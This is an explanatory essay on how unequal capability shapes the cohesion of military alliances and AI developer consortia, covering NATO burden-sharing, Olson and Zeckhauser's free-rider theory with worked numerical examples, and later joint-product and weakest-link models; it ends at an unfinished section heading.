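# How unequal capability affects whether alliances and developer consortia hold together

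## What it means for an unequal group to hold together

Capability asymmetry means that the members of a group hold unequal amounts of the resource that matters to the group. In a military alliance, that resource is armed force or the money that buys it. Among companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), it is increasingly computing power. The usual example is the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a defence alliance of 32 North American and European states. The United States accounted for about 60% of NATO members' combined defence spending in 2025, according to *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* in The Brussels Times. Economists and political scientists have asked since at least the 1960s how such inequality affects who pays, who stays and who keeps their promises. The same questions now arise for AI companies that share safety information or consider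 limits on what they build, and for governments that might pool or restrict advanced chips.

### Alliances and consortia

An alliance is a promise between states about how they will act in a conflict. Scholars disagree about how formal the promise has to be, and Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, a study of US alliances in Asia, describes the range of views. Stephen Walt counts informal security cooperation. Glenn Snyder requires a formal association concerning the use or non-use of force against outsiders. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset (ATOP) includes only written agreements with official signatures. ATOP records five kinds of promise, which are listed in the catalogue of QoG, a data project at the University of Gothenburg. Two commit a state to fight: to defend a partner under attack, and to fight alongside it in other circumstances. The other three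 commit a state to stay out of its partner's wars, to refrain from attacking it, or to consult it in a crisis, so a state can be an ally without promising to fight.

Walt's definition of an alliance covers Israel and Taiwan's ties with the United States, but ATOP's does not. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* classes both as quasi-allies of the United States, with close defence ties but no formal American commitment to defend them. ATOP's narrower definition works better for asking whether members keep their promises, because it requires a promise that can be identified. The wording of that promise can still be open to argument. Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, treat the written form as central but still find considerable flexibility in the clauses.

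A developer consortium is a group of companies that pool research, agree on standards or accept common limits on what they build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded one, the non-profit Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*: flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Exchanging this information is a form of pooling, which the law treats quite differently from restraint, such as a promise to delay a model.

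States may agree to almost any limits on their own armed forces, but competing companies have less freedom to limit their products, because an agreement among rivals to hold back can be an illegal cartel. Under the US *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, courts weigh a joint research venture's actual effect on competition instead of condemning it automatically, and a venture that notifies the authorities is liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research or their production outside the venture. Such agreements are not necessarily illegal, but they lack the Act's protections, so two developers who jointly test models face less legal risk than two who agree not to train a larger one. After the US antitrust agencies invited comments on business collaboration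 in February 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked them for explicit safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Alliances and consortia also differ in what they hide and from whom. Allied states hide their plans from an enemy, and before the First World War they often hid the treaty as well. Members of a consortium compete with one another, so each has secrets to keep from the others. US law still makes membership fairly visible. A venture that wants the limit on damages must name its members to the authorities, who publish the names and the general area of work, and it must report any change of membership within 90 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential. An outsider can therefore find out who has left such a venture much more easily than who is cheating inside it.

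No court will order a state to go to war. Allies also cannot make each other pay, as Harrison (2019) observes in *The Cold War*, a lecture on burden-sharing. When NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte wanted higher spending, he asked parliamentarians for credible national plans, as Calea Europeană reported in *Mark Rutte cere aliaților NATO planuri credibile pentru investiții*. Companies can in principle bind each other with contracts that courts enforce, but the members of the Frontier Model Forum have chosen a less binding arrangement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange of information as voluntary.

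### Contributing, staying and keeping promises

A group "holds together" can mean that its members contribute, that they stay, or that they keep their promises when doing so requires sacrifice. People often confuse these meanings, but a group can do well in one sense and fail in another.

NATO kept its members for decades even though they contributed poorly. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser noted that members had systematically failed to supply the number of army divisions they themselves had declared necessary. In 2014 only 3 of 27 members spent 2% of GDP on defence, and in 2022 only 7 of 29 did, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*. No member left over this, and two more states joined between 2014 and 2022.

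Contributions have since risen sharply. All members reached the 2% target in 2025, as Airforce Technology reported, and NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) puts the increase in European and Canadian spending that year at nearly 20%. But spending figures don't show how much members trust their allies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, President Biden pledged to defend all of NATO's territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* takes such behaviour as a sign that the pledge had not reassured the most exposed members. The invasion alone might explain much of the increase, since a country next to a war has reason to arm whatever it thinks of its allies. Doubts about an ally also don't necessarily lead members to leave. The Strategist's *Australia and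 Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports that core US allies have not turned to hedging, despite sharper worries about American reliability.

A member can also leave an alliance without breaking the terms of its treaty. The United States ended its defence treaty with the Republic of China (Taiwan) in 1980 because Beijing had made this a condition of diplomatic relations. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on a year's notice, which Washington gave. Henry still counts this as abandonment, which is reasonable because Taiwan lost its defence guarantee.

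Austria-Hungary and Italy are the opposite case, because they remained formal allies until the alliance was needed. Harrison cites evidence that they treated each other as rivals even while allied before 1914. When war broke out that year, Italy stayed neutral on the ground that the alliance was defensive and Austria-Hungary had started the fighting. Whether Italy broke its word depends on how one reads the treaty. The two countries became enemies in 1915.

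This dependence on wording affects every attempt to measure how often allies keep their promises. Earlier research had suggested that a state's allies join it in war only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds and colleagues, 2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances and, after accounting for those circumstances, estimated that allies kept their commitments about 75% of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50%. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over two hundred years. Their rate is lower after 1945, particularly for alliances with more than two members, though that result depends on a small number of closely related cases.

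FFI's *Measuring alliance reliability*, which concentrates on the United States, points out that the samples behind these percentages contain only alliances that faced an interstate war. An alliance that deters every attack on its members is never counted, so the method may miss the most successful alliances. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a given ally will honor its commitment.

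The Frontier Model Forum passes the tests of membership and contribution, at least by its own account. Its *Progress Update* (February 2026) states that member firms have shared the information that the agreement covers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals also use the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs, against the terms of service, to improve its own system. But each company is protecting its own product here, so this cooperation is little evidence of what any of them would do if a promise required it to give up revenue or a lead.

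### What members share, and what they could get elsewhere

How hard it is to secure contributions depends partly on what the group produces. Olson and Zeckhauser describe a collective good as one that non-payers cannot feasibly be kept from and that costs little or nothing to supply to one more member. A benefit with both properties is a public good. Deterring an attack on a whole region is an example, because even a state that spends nothing is safer. Members then have a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while contributing little.

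Members can use a club good, such as the Forum's reports of model flaws, without leaving less for each other, and they can keep outsiders from using it. A private good benefits only its holder. In 1964 Portugal spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, the second-highest share in NATO, after the United States, and Harrison attributes this to its colonial wars, which did nothing for the other allies. Armies usually supply a mixture of these kinds of goods. Unlike an alliance that supplies only deterrence, a group that supplies a club good can threaten to cut off members who don't contribute.

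Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is a private good by default, because a processor running one company's job cannot run another's at the same time. Companies or governments that pool compute have to decide who gets which hours, a dispute they would not have over a shared safety report.

An outside option is what a member would get if it left the group or if the group collapsed. In the late 1970s, Washington's outside option to its treaty with Taiwan included diplomatic relations with Beijing. Henry treats an alliance as lasting as long as each member judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that judgment depends partly on the member's alternatives. An alliance can therefore fail even when it is no worse than before, because a better option has become available to one of its members.

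### Measuring the inequality

Suppose four companies hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of one group's compute, and two companies hold 60% and 40% of another's. Which group is more unequal?

| Measure | 60/20/10/10 | 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member's share | 60% | 60% |
| Ratio of first to second | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Lowest possible sum for that number of members | 0.25 | 0.50 |

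The strongest member's share is the same in both groups. The ratio makes the group of four more unequal, but the sum of squared shares makes the pair more unequal. This sum, which competition authorities call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use to measure market concentration, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42 for the four and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the pair. Much of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the number of members. The index for a pair can never be below 0.50, so the pair is almost as equal as possible, while the four are well above the 0.25 that equal shares would give them.

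The ratio is the natural measure of whether the second member could take over the strongest member's role, while the sum of squares describes how concentrated the resource is across the whole group. If the three smaller companies could act as one, they would control the same 40% as the single rival in the other group, so their ability to coordinate matters as much as anything in the table.

How unequal an alliance looks also depends on what is counted. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964, the United States had about 60% of NATO's combined national product and about 71% of its defence spending. The second-largest member was West Germany by national product and Britain by defence spending. In 2025 the American shares were 52% of GDP and 60% of defence spending. At current prices and exchange rates, UK Defence Journal's *NATO defence spending set to reach 1.6 trillion in 2025* (2025)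 puts American spending at an estimated $980 billion of $1.59 trillion, or about 62%. The United States no longer spends the most per head of population, because Norway has overtaken it, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025). Per-head spending may be the right measure for an argument about fairness, but it is a poor guide to who could defend Europe.

### A large share and an indispensable one

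Comparing members' shares of a resource also ignores the fact that its units are often not interchangeable. In 1964 Turkey had about 0.7% of NATO's combined national product, but it controlled the Bosporus and the Dardanelles, the only sea passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. No amount of American spending could have bought a second one. Military bases can be just as hard to replace when their value depends on their location, and Henry notes that bases are among the things a weaker ally may offer in return for protection. Liff (2026), in *The US-Japan Alliance under Trump 2.0*, reports that Japan's standing in Washington as the "indispensable ally" has become firmly entrenched, although the United States is far stronger.

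The Dutch company ASML is the clearest case in computing. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A group of governments that ranked its members by installed compute would put the Netherlands far down the list and badly underestimate what the group could lose if the Dutch left.

Even a member that pays 60% of a budget is easy to replace if the others can afford to pay more, however painful they find it. A member's indispensability therefore depends on how long the others would need to replace what it brings, and at what cost. This can change over time. A rival supplier or a new base can make a small member replaceable, though the advantages of geography tend to last. Being indispensable is also different from being pivotal, which means that the others would give up the agreement if that member left. They might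 carry on with a worse agreement after losing an indispensable member, or abandon one they could still have afforded after losing a replaceable member.

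## Why the largest member tends to pay more than its share

In the summer of 1965 the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Department of Defense, asked the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser to develop an argument explaining to America's NATO allies why they should spend more. Instead, they concluded that the allies were already giving about as much help as the United States should expect. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that this extremely disappointed their superiors, and presumably the client.

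NATO's European members devoted a smaller share of their income to defence than the United States did, even though they were much nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. Some observers attributed this to American moral superiority, others to irresponsible allies or to the members' increasingly different aims. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether national interest alone could explain it.

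### The premises and the mechanism

Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Each government weighs extra defence against the other things the money could buy, and considers only its own national interest.
2. Defence within the alliance is a public good, so one member's forces also protect the others.
3. Each government sets its own budget, pays the full cost of whatever it adds, and takes the other members' budgets as given.
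4. A larger member places a higher absolute value on an additional unit of defence. If two countries have the same income per head and the same tastes, but one has twice the population, that country values the unit twice as much.
5. A unit of defence costs the same in every member state.

An ally's forces work like a gift of income. If they provide protection for which a government would otherwise have paid $10 billion, that government is $10 billion better off, but it has received the whole gift as defence. It would usually prefer to take some of the gain as roads or lower taxes, so it cuts its own military budget when its allies provide more.

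Olson and Zeckhauser represent this with reaction curves. A government's curve shows how much it would spend on defence if its ally spent nothing, $1 billion, $2 billion, and so on. It slopes downward because the government would spend less as its ally spent more. Where the two countries' curves cross, neither government wants to change its budget given what the other is spending. If one country wants far more defence than the other, its curve lies outside the other's at every point, so the curves never cross and that country ends up supplying everything. The alliance then has exactly as much defence as that country would have bought on its own.

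### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the extreme case with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. They use a diagram, but numbers make the result easier to follow. Let Q be the total amount of defence, which costs 1 per unit. Big values it at 40√Q and Little at 20√Q. An additional unit is therefore worth 20/√Q to Big and 10/√Q to Little, so each unit is worth less than the one before. A country on its own keeps buying until the next unit is worth only what it costs, so Big buys 400 units and Little buys 100. Big's defence is worth 800 to it and costs 400, for a net benefit of 400. Little's is worth 200 and costs 100, for a net benefit of 100.

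If Big and Little ally and both keep buying as before, they will share 500 units, and the last unit will be worth about 0.89 to Big and 0.45 to Little. A unit costs 1, so both cut back. Big stops cutting when the total reaches 400. Little would never pay for a unit beyond the hundredth, so with 400 available it buys nothing. The only stable outcome is that Big buys all 400 units and Little benefits from them for free.

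| | Defence | Big pays | Big nets | Little pays | Little nets | Joint net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 400 and 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Allied, separate budgets | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| Best total, cost split two to one | 900 | 600 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

Big receives two-thirds of the alliance's benefits and pays all of its costs. By Olson and Zeckhauser's definition, this burden is disproportionate because Big's share of the costs is larger than its share of the benefits.

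The alliance also buys too little. At 400 units, one more would cost 1 and be worth 1 to Big and 0.5 to Little, or 1.5 together. They would do best jointly by buying 900 units, where the values they place on one more unit add up to its cost of 1. Neither will buy that many alone, because each weighs only its own benefit against the full price.

Even if Big and Little negotiate a deal to buy the larger force, which costs 900, Big will pay more than its share. Splitting the bill two to one would match their benefits, but it would leave Little with a net benefit of 300, and Little gets 400 by doing nothing. Little will therefore accept the larger force only if it pays no more than 200, and Big will accept only if Little pays at least 100. Any deal acceptable to both has Big paying between 700 and 800, which is more than its two-thirds share of 600.

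### Reasons to stay and reasons to join

Big Atlantis nets 400 whether it is alone or allied, so the shared good gives it no reason to join or leave. A politician there who promised to save money by quitting the alliance would be wrong, since Big would go on buying the same 400 units for itself. But if membership had a drawback, such as a loss of freedom to act, Big would get no extra benefit from the shared good to offset it.

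Little gains 300 from Big's protection, but it may not need the treaty to get it. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a state may sit behind an ally's territory, so that others can hardly avoid protecting it. If such a state finds membership burdensome, it may have an incentive to stay out of the formal organisation, or to withdraw where the law allows. If protection were a pure public good, neither Atlantis would have much reason to sign anything. Strong states that do sign must have other reasons, such as the bases or influence they obtain in return.

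Big would also struggle to make Little pay by threatening to stop buying. Suppose Big announces that it will buy nothing. If Little believed this, it would buy 100 units for itself. Big would then gain by adding 300 more, which would raise its net benefit to 500. Little can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

Olson and Zeckhauser give several reasons why real bargaining tends to favour the smaller ally too. A large country values a given amount of force more highly, so it loses more by withholding its contribution. It also has less to gain, because a small ally could add only a little even if it gave in. And carrying out a threat to disarm may be irreversible. If the United States disarmed to put pressure on Europe and the Soviet Union took advantage, the money saved would be of little use.

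A treaty can further weaken the larger member's bargaining position. Treaties usually bind members for a period without settling who pays for what, so a large state that signs one gives up its best source of leverage, the threat not to defend a partner that refuses to contribute. This argument assumes that the large state regards its promise as binding. A strong state that openly questions whether it will defend low spenders recovers some of that leverage but weakens the deterrence the treaty was supposed to provide.

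### Where the imbalance weakens

Income effects reduce the imbalance. A large state that has already spent a lot on defence becomes less willing to spend more, which leaves some of the defence for its smaller ally to provide. The Atlantis example has no such effect, because Big's demand for an additional unit doesn't depend on how much it has already spent. Olson and Zeckhauser thought income effects were probably very important in practice, because real governments find it hard to raise taxes far above customary levels.

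How much difference this makes depends on preferences, but a modest inequality in size can produce a very large inequality in effort, even after allowing for income effects. Suppose two countries have incomes of 100 and 95, and each wants a tenth of its resources in the form of defence, counting its ally's forces among those resources. They settle at spending about 7.6 and 2.6. If the smaller country's income fell to 90, it would spend nothing.

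The imbalance can disappear in an all-out war or a period of extreme insecurity. A threatened state may want so much more defence than it can afford that it doesn't cut its own spending when its allies help. Britain received more and more American support between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised, yet it maintained or even increased its own war effort. Even then, the alliance as a whole buys too little defence if its members would value additional forces.

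In quieter times, private benefits matter because forces that a member keeps for its own purposes can also strengthen the alliance. Portugal's forces in Angola, for example, may have added to NATO's total strength, and so may forces that allies keep partly because they distrust each other. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that a decline in friendship among allies need not make an alliance less effective, because members who quarrel keep larger forces even though they coordinate badly. They suggested that the United States should perhaps not hope for too much unity, because it might prove extremely expensive.

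The cost of defence can also differ between countries. A small state can often raise a useful conventional army with the first few per cent of its income, before conscription starts to take people the economy can less easily spare. This keeps small members' spending above the very low level the simple model predicts. Olson and Zeckhauser treat geography as another influence on how highly a state values defence, so a country on the enemy's border may count as "large" in their sense even if its economy is small. This makes the theory more general but harder to test, since nobody observes these valuations directly.

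### The 1964 figures

For their main test, Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that alliance members with a larger gross national product (GNP) value defence more. The theory then predicts that these members will spend a larger percentage of their GNP on their armed forces.

| Country | GNP, 1964 ($ billion) | Defence, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.03 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.87 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 7.0 |
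| France | 73.40 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.63 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 38.14 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.00 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.43 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.69 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.64 | 3.9 |
| Greece | 4.31 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.88 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 1.7 |

Olson and Zeckhauser calculated the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of GNP it spent on defence. A rank correlation equals 1 if the countries come in the same order on both measures, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. The correlation was 0.49, statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, and 0.635 in the data for 1960. Income per head doesn't explain the result. Countries with higher income per head spent, if anything, a slightly smaller share of GNP on defence, and the relationship with size remained after controlling for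 income per head.

Portugal is by far the worst fit, ranking thirteenth in GNP and second in defence share. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.73. Its colonial wars are a good reason to leave it out, since the theory allows for private benefits of that kind. But the result also depends heavily on the United States, which ranks first on both measures, and Luxembourg, which ranks last on both. Among the other twelve countries, the correlation is only 0.19, or 0.55 if Portugal is also excluded. The figures fit a general tendency for larger members to make a greater effort, though fourteen countries is a small sample for establishing it.

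The spending figures fit the model's extreme case much less well. Belgium's economy was about 2% the size of America's, and the simple version of the model predicts that it would spend nothing on defense, but it spent 3.7% of GNP. Something other than the shared good, or a strong income effect, must have kept small members' budgets up.

A country's whole military budget is also a flawed measure of its contribution to NATO, because some of that spending may serve aims its allies don't share. An American division in Asia, for example, is counted as a contribution to the defence of Europe. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that Greece, Turkey and Portugal had such aims, and that nobody could say objectively which part of their spending served the alliance. They expected these differences to cancel out across countries, and noted that Germany and Italy, which spent less than predicted, had few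 military interests outside NATO. But if large powers have more outside interests than small ones, as they may, the differences don't cancel out. Later researchers have tried other tests. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Neumayer and Plumper (2014) found that smaller allies do free-ride, but that the larger among them do so no less than the very small.

Olson and Zeckhauser also examined the United Nations, which assigns each member a quota, to see whether larger countries paid a larger fraction of theirs. Across 97 members in 1961, the correlation between GNP and the fraction paid was 0.404, which is moderate but very unlikely to be chance in a sample of that size. The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. The correlation between a donor's national income and the share of it given in aid was a strong 0.77 in one set of figures for 1960, but 0.439 in another for 1962, too weak to be significant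 with only twelve donors. They drew no firm conclusion, and thought that donors' interests in their own past and present colonies probably played a large part.

### Sharing the cost of the next unit

NATO members paid for common infrastructure, such as supply depots and pipelines, differently from the rest of their defence. They divided the cost by negotiated percentages, so a government that wanted another pipeline paid only its own percentage of the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that large members would carry a smaller share of this burden than of other defence spending, and their figures for 1960 show a large difference. The United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military spending, but paid 37% of infrastructure costs. Norway had about 0.5% of the income and 0.3% of the military spending, but paid 2.2% of infrastructure costs. Smaller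 members generally devoted a larger share of their income to infrastructure than larger ones did, with a correlation of −0.538.

This is probably Olson and Zeckhauser's most persuasive evidence, because the same countries behaved so differently under a different rule. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The facilities stood in continental Europe, became the host country's property and brought it foreign exchange. They also cost much less than armies, so a small state could gain some prestige by paying generously. Olson and Zeckhauser mention all of this.

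They mainly proposed extending the same principle, so that members would share the cost of each additional unit of defence in proportion to what that unit was worth to them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had taught both men, had suggested something similar, in which each country would pay a fixed percentage of a total that was left open. A country with a 10% share would then get ten dollars' worth of forces for every dollar it spent, which would give it a reason to support a larger total.

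In the Atlantis example, a two-to-one division of the entire cost fails because Little prefers its free ride. But the incentive to expand depends only on who pays for additional units. If Big keeps paying for the first 400 units alone and the two countries split the cost of the next 500 two to one, both want exactly 900. Big pays about 733 and nets 467, while Little pays about 167 and nets 433, so both do better than the 400 they netted before. Chen and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, proposed this type of solution for climate agreements, in which countries bargain from the free-riding outcome to an efficient one. Such an agreement preserves the advantage the small members already had, but a large member that insists on correcting past unfairness first may get nothing.

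If each ally paid the others whatever their forces were worth to it, the alliance would buy too much defence, as Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) showed in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*. An ally that arms would receive compensation for the full benefit to the others and would also owe them less, because their forces are worth less to it once it has more of its own. Under this rule, the two Atlantises would buy about 1,280 units instead of 900.

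The 1967 paper adds that an alliance with separate budgets does not produce its defence where it is cheapest. It would cost less for each member to specialise, perhaps with the United States supplying missiles, Britain a navy and Turkey infantry. The most efficient producer of defence should supply more of it and receive other goods from its allies in exchange. Whether every member contributes an equal percentage of GNP is therefore not a test of efficiency, although equal percentages may be an attractive rule for other reasons. Specialisation also makes members dependent on each other. Richard Cooper, an economist who commented on the paper, replied that allies would have good reason to resist it, because their interests begin to diverge if deterrence fails.

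Small members could also merge. A union of two Little Atlantises would value defence at 40√Q, as much as Big does, and could no longer count on Big to buy all 400 units. A union of three would value it at 60√Q and buy 900 units, and Big would free-ride. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a union of NATO's smaller members could benefit the United States. Zeckhauser later applied the idea to the European Union's joint climate pledge of 2015, arguing that its members would have promised less in total if they had acted separately.

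Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that appeals to fairness would work. If small allies contribute little because it is in their interest, lecturing them will mostly cause resentment. A disproportionate burden can also be fair. They cited a calculation by Jacques van Ypersele, then a doctoral student at Yale, who used the progressivity of British taxes as his standard. He found that the larger European members paid too much and the small ones too little, while the United States, being rich, paid about the right amount.

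### When more inequality helps

Half a century later Zeckhauser returned to the question of whether inequality helps or hurts a group. He imagines four farmers who share a pasture. Each has four sheep, but there is only enough grass for twelve. They easily agree on three sheep each, because any other division is hard to defend. In a second version, the farmers have different numbers of animals, and one has a special breed of larger sheep and another an elephant. Each farmer proposes a principle that favours his own herd, and the pasture collapses while they argue. Moderate inequality makes agreement harder because it removes the obvious rule.

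NATO was very unequal, yet it supplied deterrence for decades. Zeckhauser argues that once a group becomes unbalanced enough, it may do better, because one member cares enough and has enough to provide most of the good by itself, without first agreeing on a formula for each member's share. He gives the nineteenth-century British navy as another example, since it could keep the seas open for everyone.

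This works only when one member's effort can make up for the others' inaction. Zeckhauser calls defence a contribution problem, in which one country could in theory do everything. Climate change is a denial problem, in which everyone has to hold back. Even if the United States and China both cut their emissions to zero, greenhouse gases would keep accumulating if the rest of the world carried on as before. Size is much less useful here, and the dozens of smaller emitters keep their bargaining power as potential free-riders.

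Members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, keep the price of oil up by holding back production. Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, was large enough to have a substantial effect on the price alone, and for years it cut production by more than its share. When it decided to pump heavily instead, the price plummeted. Zeckhauser wrote in 2015 that OPEC had effectively fallen apart. That was premature, since its members agreed on new cuts the following year, but Saudi Arabia had still been able to suspend the arrangement for everyone by no longer making the largest cuts.

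## When the free-riding prediction fails

Little Atlantis can buy no defence and still be safe because each unit of Big Atlantis's defence protects Little Atlantis as well as a unit of its own would. Real allies' forces seldom do this. An air-defence battery in Poland doesn't cover Greece, and an army sent to one border can't also guard another.

### How public is defence?

NATO's protection is only partly a public good, because the alliance can exclude some countries, and protecting another member can leave less protection for the others.

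Ukraine borders four NATO members. When Russia invaded it in 2022, NATO members sent weapons but did not fight for it as they have promised to fight for one another. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, applied to join within three months. They would have had little reason to apply if outsiders already received the same benefits as members. An invading army would have to cross NATO territory to reach Austria or Switzerland, so the alliance would find it much harder to exclude them from its protection than a country on its edge.

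How much protection allies lose when another country joins depends on the kind of force. A threat of nuclear retaliation can cover another ally at little extra cost, provided the enemy believes it, but soldiers are spread thinner when they have a longer front to defend. An alliance with 300,000 troops on a 1,000-kilometre front has 300 per kilometre. If a new member adds 500 kilometres and no troops, the density falls to 200 per kilometre. The newcomer would have to bring 150,000 soldiers to leave its partners as well protected as before.

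### Three benefits from one budget

The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built these complications into the theory, beginning with Sandler and Jon Cauley's *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975). In their joint-product model, the same military spending produces up to three kinds of benefit. It deters attacks on the whole alliance. It protects particular places if deterrence fails, which helps some members more than others. It also gives the spender private gains, such as control of a colony, help after a flood, or prestige.

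A government keeps buying defence until the value it gets from the next unit equals the unit's cost. That value includes the unit's contribution to shared deterrence and its local and private benefits. Allied forces make the contribution to deterrence less valuable, because the government already has plenty of deterrence, but they have much less effect on the value of the local and private benefits. A government may therefore have good reason to keep buying even when its allies are heavily armed.

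In the Atlantis example, suppose Little's forces also guard its coast. Guarding it with *q* units is worth an extra 10√*q* to Little and nothing to Big. Big still buys until the total reaches 400. At that point, another unit is worth 0.5 to Little as shared deterrence and 5/√*q* for guarding the coast, which is also 0.5 when *q* is 100. Little therefore buys 100 units and Big buys 300. Little now gets 38% of the benefits and pays 25% of the costs, whereas before it got 33% of the benefits and paid nothing.

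Sandler predicts that the more an alliance's benefits are private or excludable, the more closely each member's payment will match what it gets. If all the benefits are shared, the model reduces to Olson and Zeckhauser's. But the match depends on private benefits mattering to every member. If we double the value of Little's coast to 20√*q* and still give Big no private benefit, Little buys all 400 units and Big pays nothing, so a large state can free-ride on a smaller one that has an urgent local problem.

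The model also allows allies' spending to rise or fall together. If an ally's missiles make a government's own tanks more useful, that government may buy more tanks. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, by contrast, governments cut their budgets when their partners arm.

This theory can explain almost any level of spending if researchers infer a small state's private benefits from its budget. They can avoid this by first identifying likely private benefits from visible evidence, such as a colonial war or a disputed border. The theory also predicts that members will leave broad deterrence to others and pay for forces that protect their own territory. Only three NATO members have nuclear weapons, which fits this prediction, though cost and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably keep the number low anyway.

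### What exclusion does to the bargain

Big's bargaining position is much stronger if it can leave Little unprotected at no cost to itself. Little nets 100 alone and 400 under Big's free protection, so it would pay up to 300 to keep that protection. That is three-quarters of what Big spends on its 400 units.

The larger force of 900 units also becomes easier to finance. Little would pay at most 200 of the 900 when it could fall back on free protection, but it would pay up to 500 now that its alternative is to defend itself alone. Big still agrees only if Little pays at least 100. If they split the gains from cooperation equally, Little pays 300 and Big pays 600, which matches the two-to-one ratio of their benefits.

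Exclusion stops the small member from exploiting the large one, but it can also let the large one exploit the small one, because nothing guarantees an equal split. If Big can make a final offer, Little may have to pay nearly 500, which is more than half the bill, for a third of the benefit.

The threat to abandon Little also has to be credible. If an enemy could use Little's territory to attack Big, abandoning Little would hurt Big too. The threat therefore works best on members whose loss would matter least to the others, and these may not be the members that pay least. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, but allies can withhold particular benefits. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, though Turkey remained a full member of NATO.

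### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that members' efforts add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the incentives change a great deal if only the best effort counts, or only the weakest.

The value of military aid to Ukraine depends mostly on the total, because a shell is equally useful whichever ally paid for it. At their July summit in Ankara, allies pledged €70 billion in equipment, assistance and training for 2026, according to NATO (2026). If the largest donor failed to contribute, it would leave the biggest gap, but the others could fill it if they could afford to.

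Codebreaking is closer to a best shot. Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher in the 1930s and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. One good solution served all three countries, and failed attempts elsewhere would have added nothing. In such cases, failure by the best-placed member matters most, and Poland's example shows that this member need not be the richest. In nuclear deterrence, the best-placed member probably is the richest. British and French arsenals add little to America's if only the strongest deterrent counts, but they are valuable insurance if America might not use its own.

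A defensive line can be only as strong as its weakest part. In November 1942 the Soviet army attacked the Romanian forces guarding the flanks of the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, who had far too few heavy anti-tank guns. Soviet troops broke through on both sides and surrounded the Sixth Army within days, despite its own strength.

| How efforts combine | Big buys | Little buys | Defence both enjoy | Whose failure matters most |
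|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 400 | 0 | 400 | The largest contributor's |
| Only the best counts | 400 | 0 | 400 | The best-placed member's |
| Only the weakest counts | 100 | 100 | 100 | The weakest member's |

In the weakest-link case, Little stops at 100 units, and Big has no reason to exceed that because its extra units would be useless. Little can't free-ride, since every unit it cuts reduces its own protection. But both countries end up with much less defence. Big can improve this by subsidising Little. If each had 225 units, Little would need a subsidy of at least 25 to be as well off as before, and Big would be willing to pay up to 75. A strong member may therefore pay for a weak one's forces even when the weak one isn't exploiting it.

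Most alliances need all three kinds of effort, so adding up the members' budgets can be misleading. An extra billion dollars in America's budget doesn't necessarily make up for a missing billion in Lithuania's.

### Tests since the 1960s

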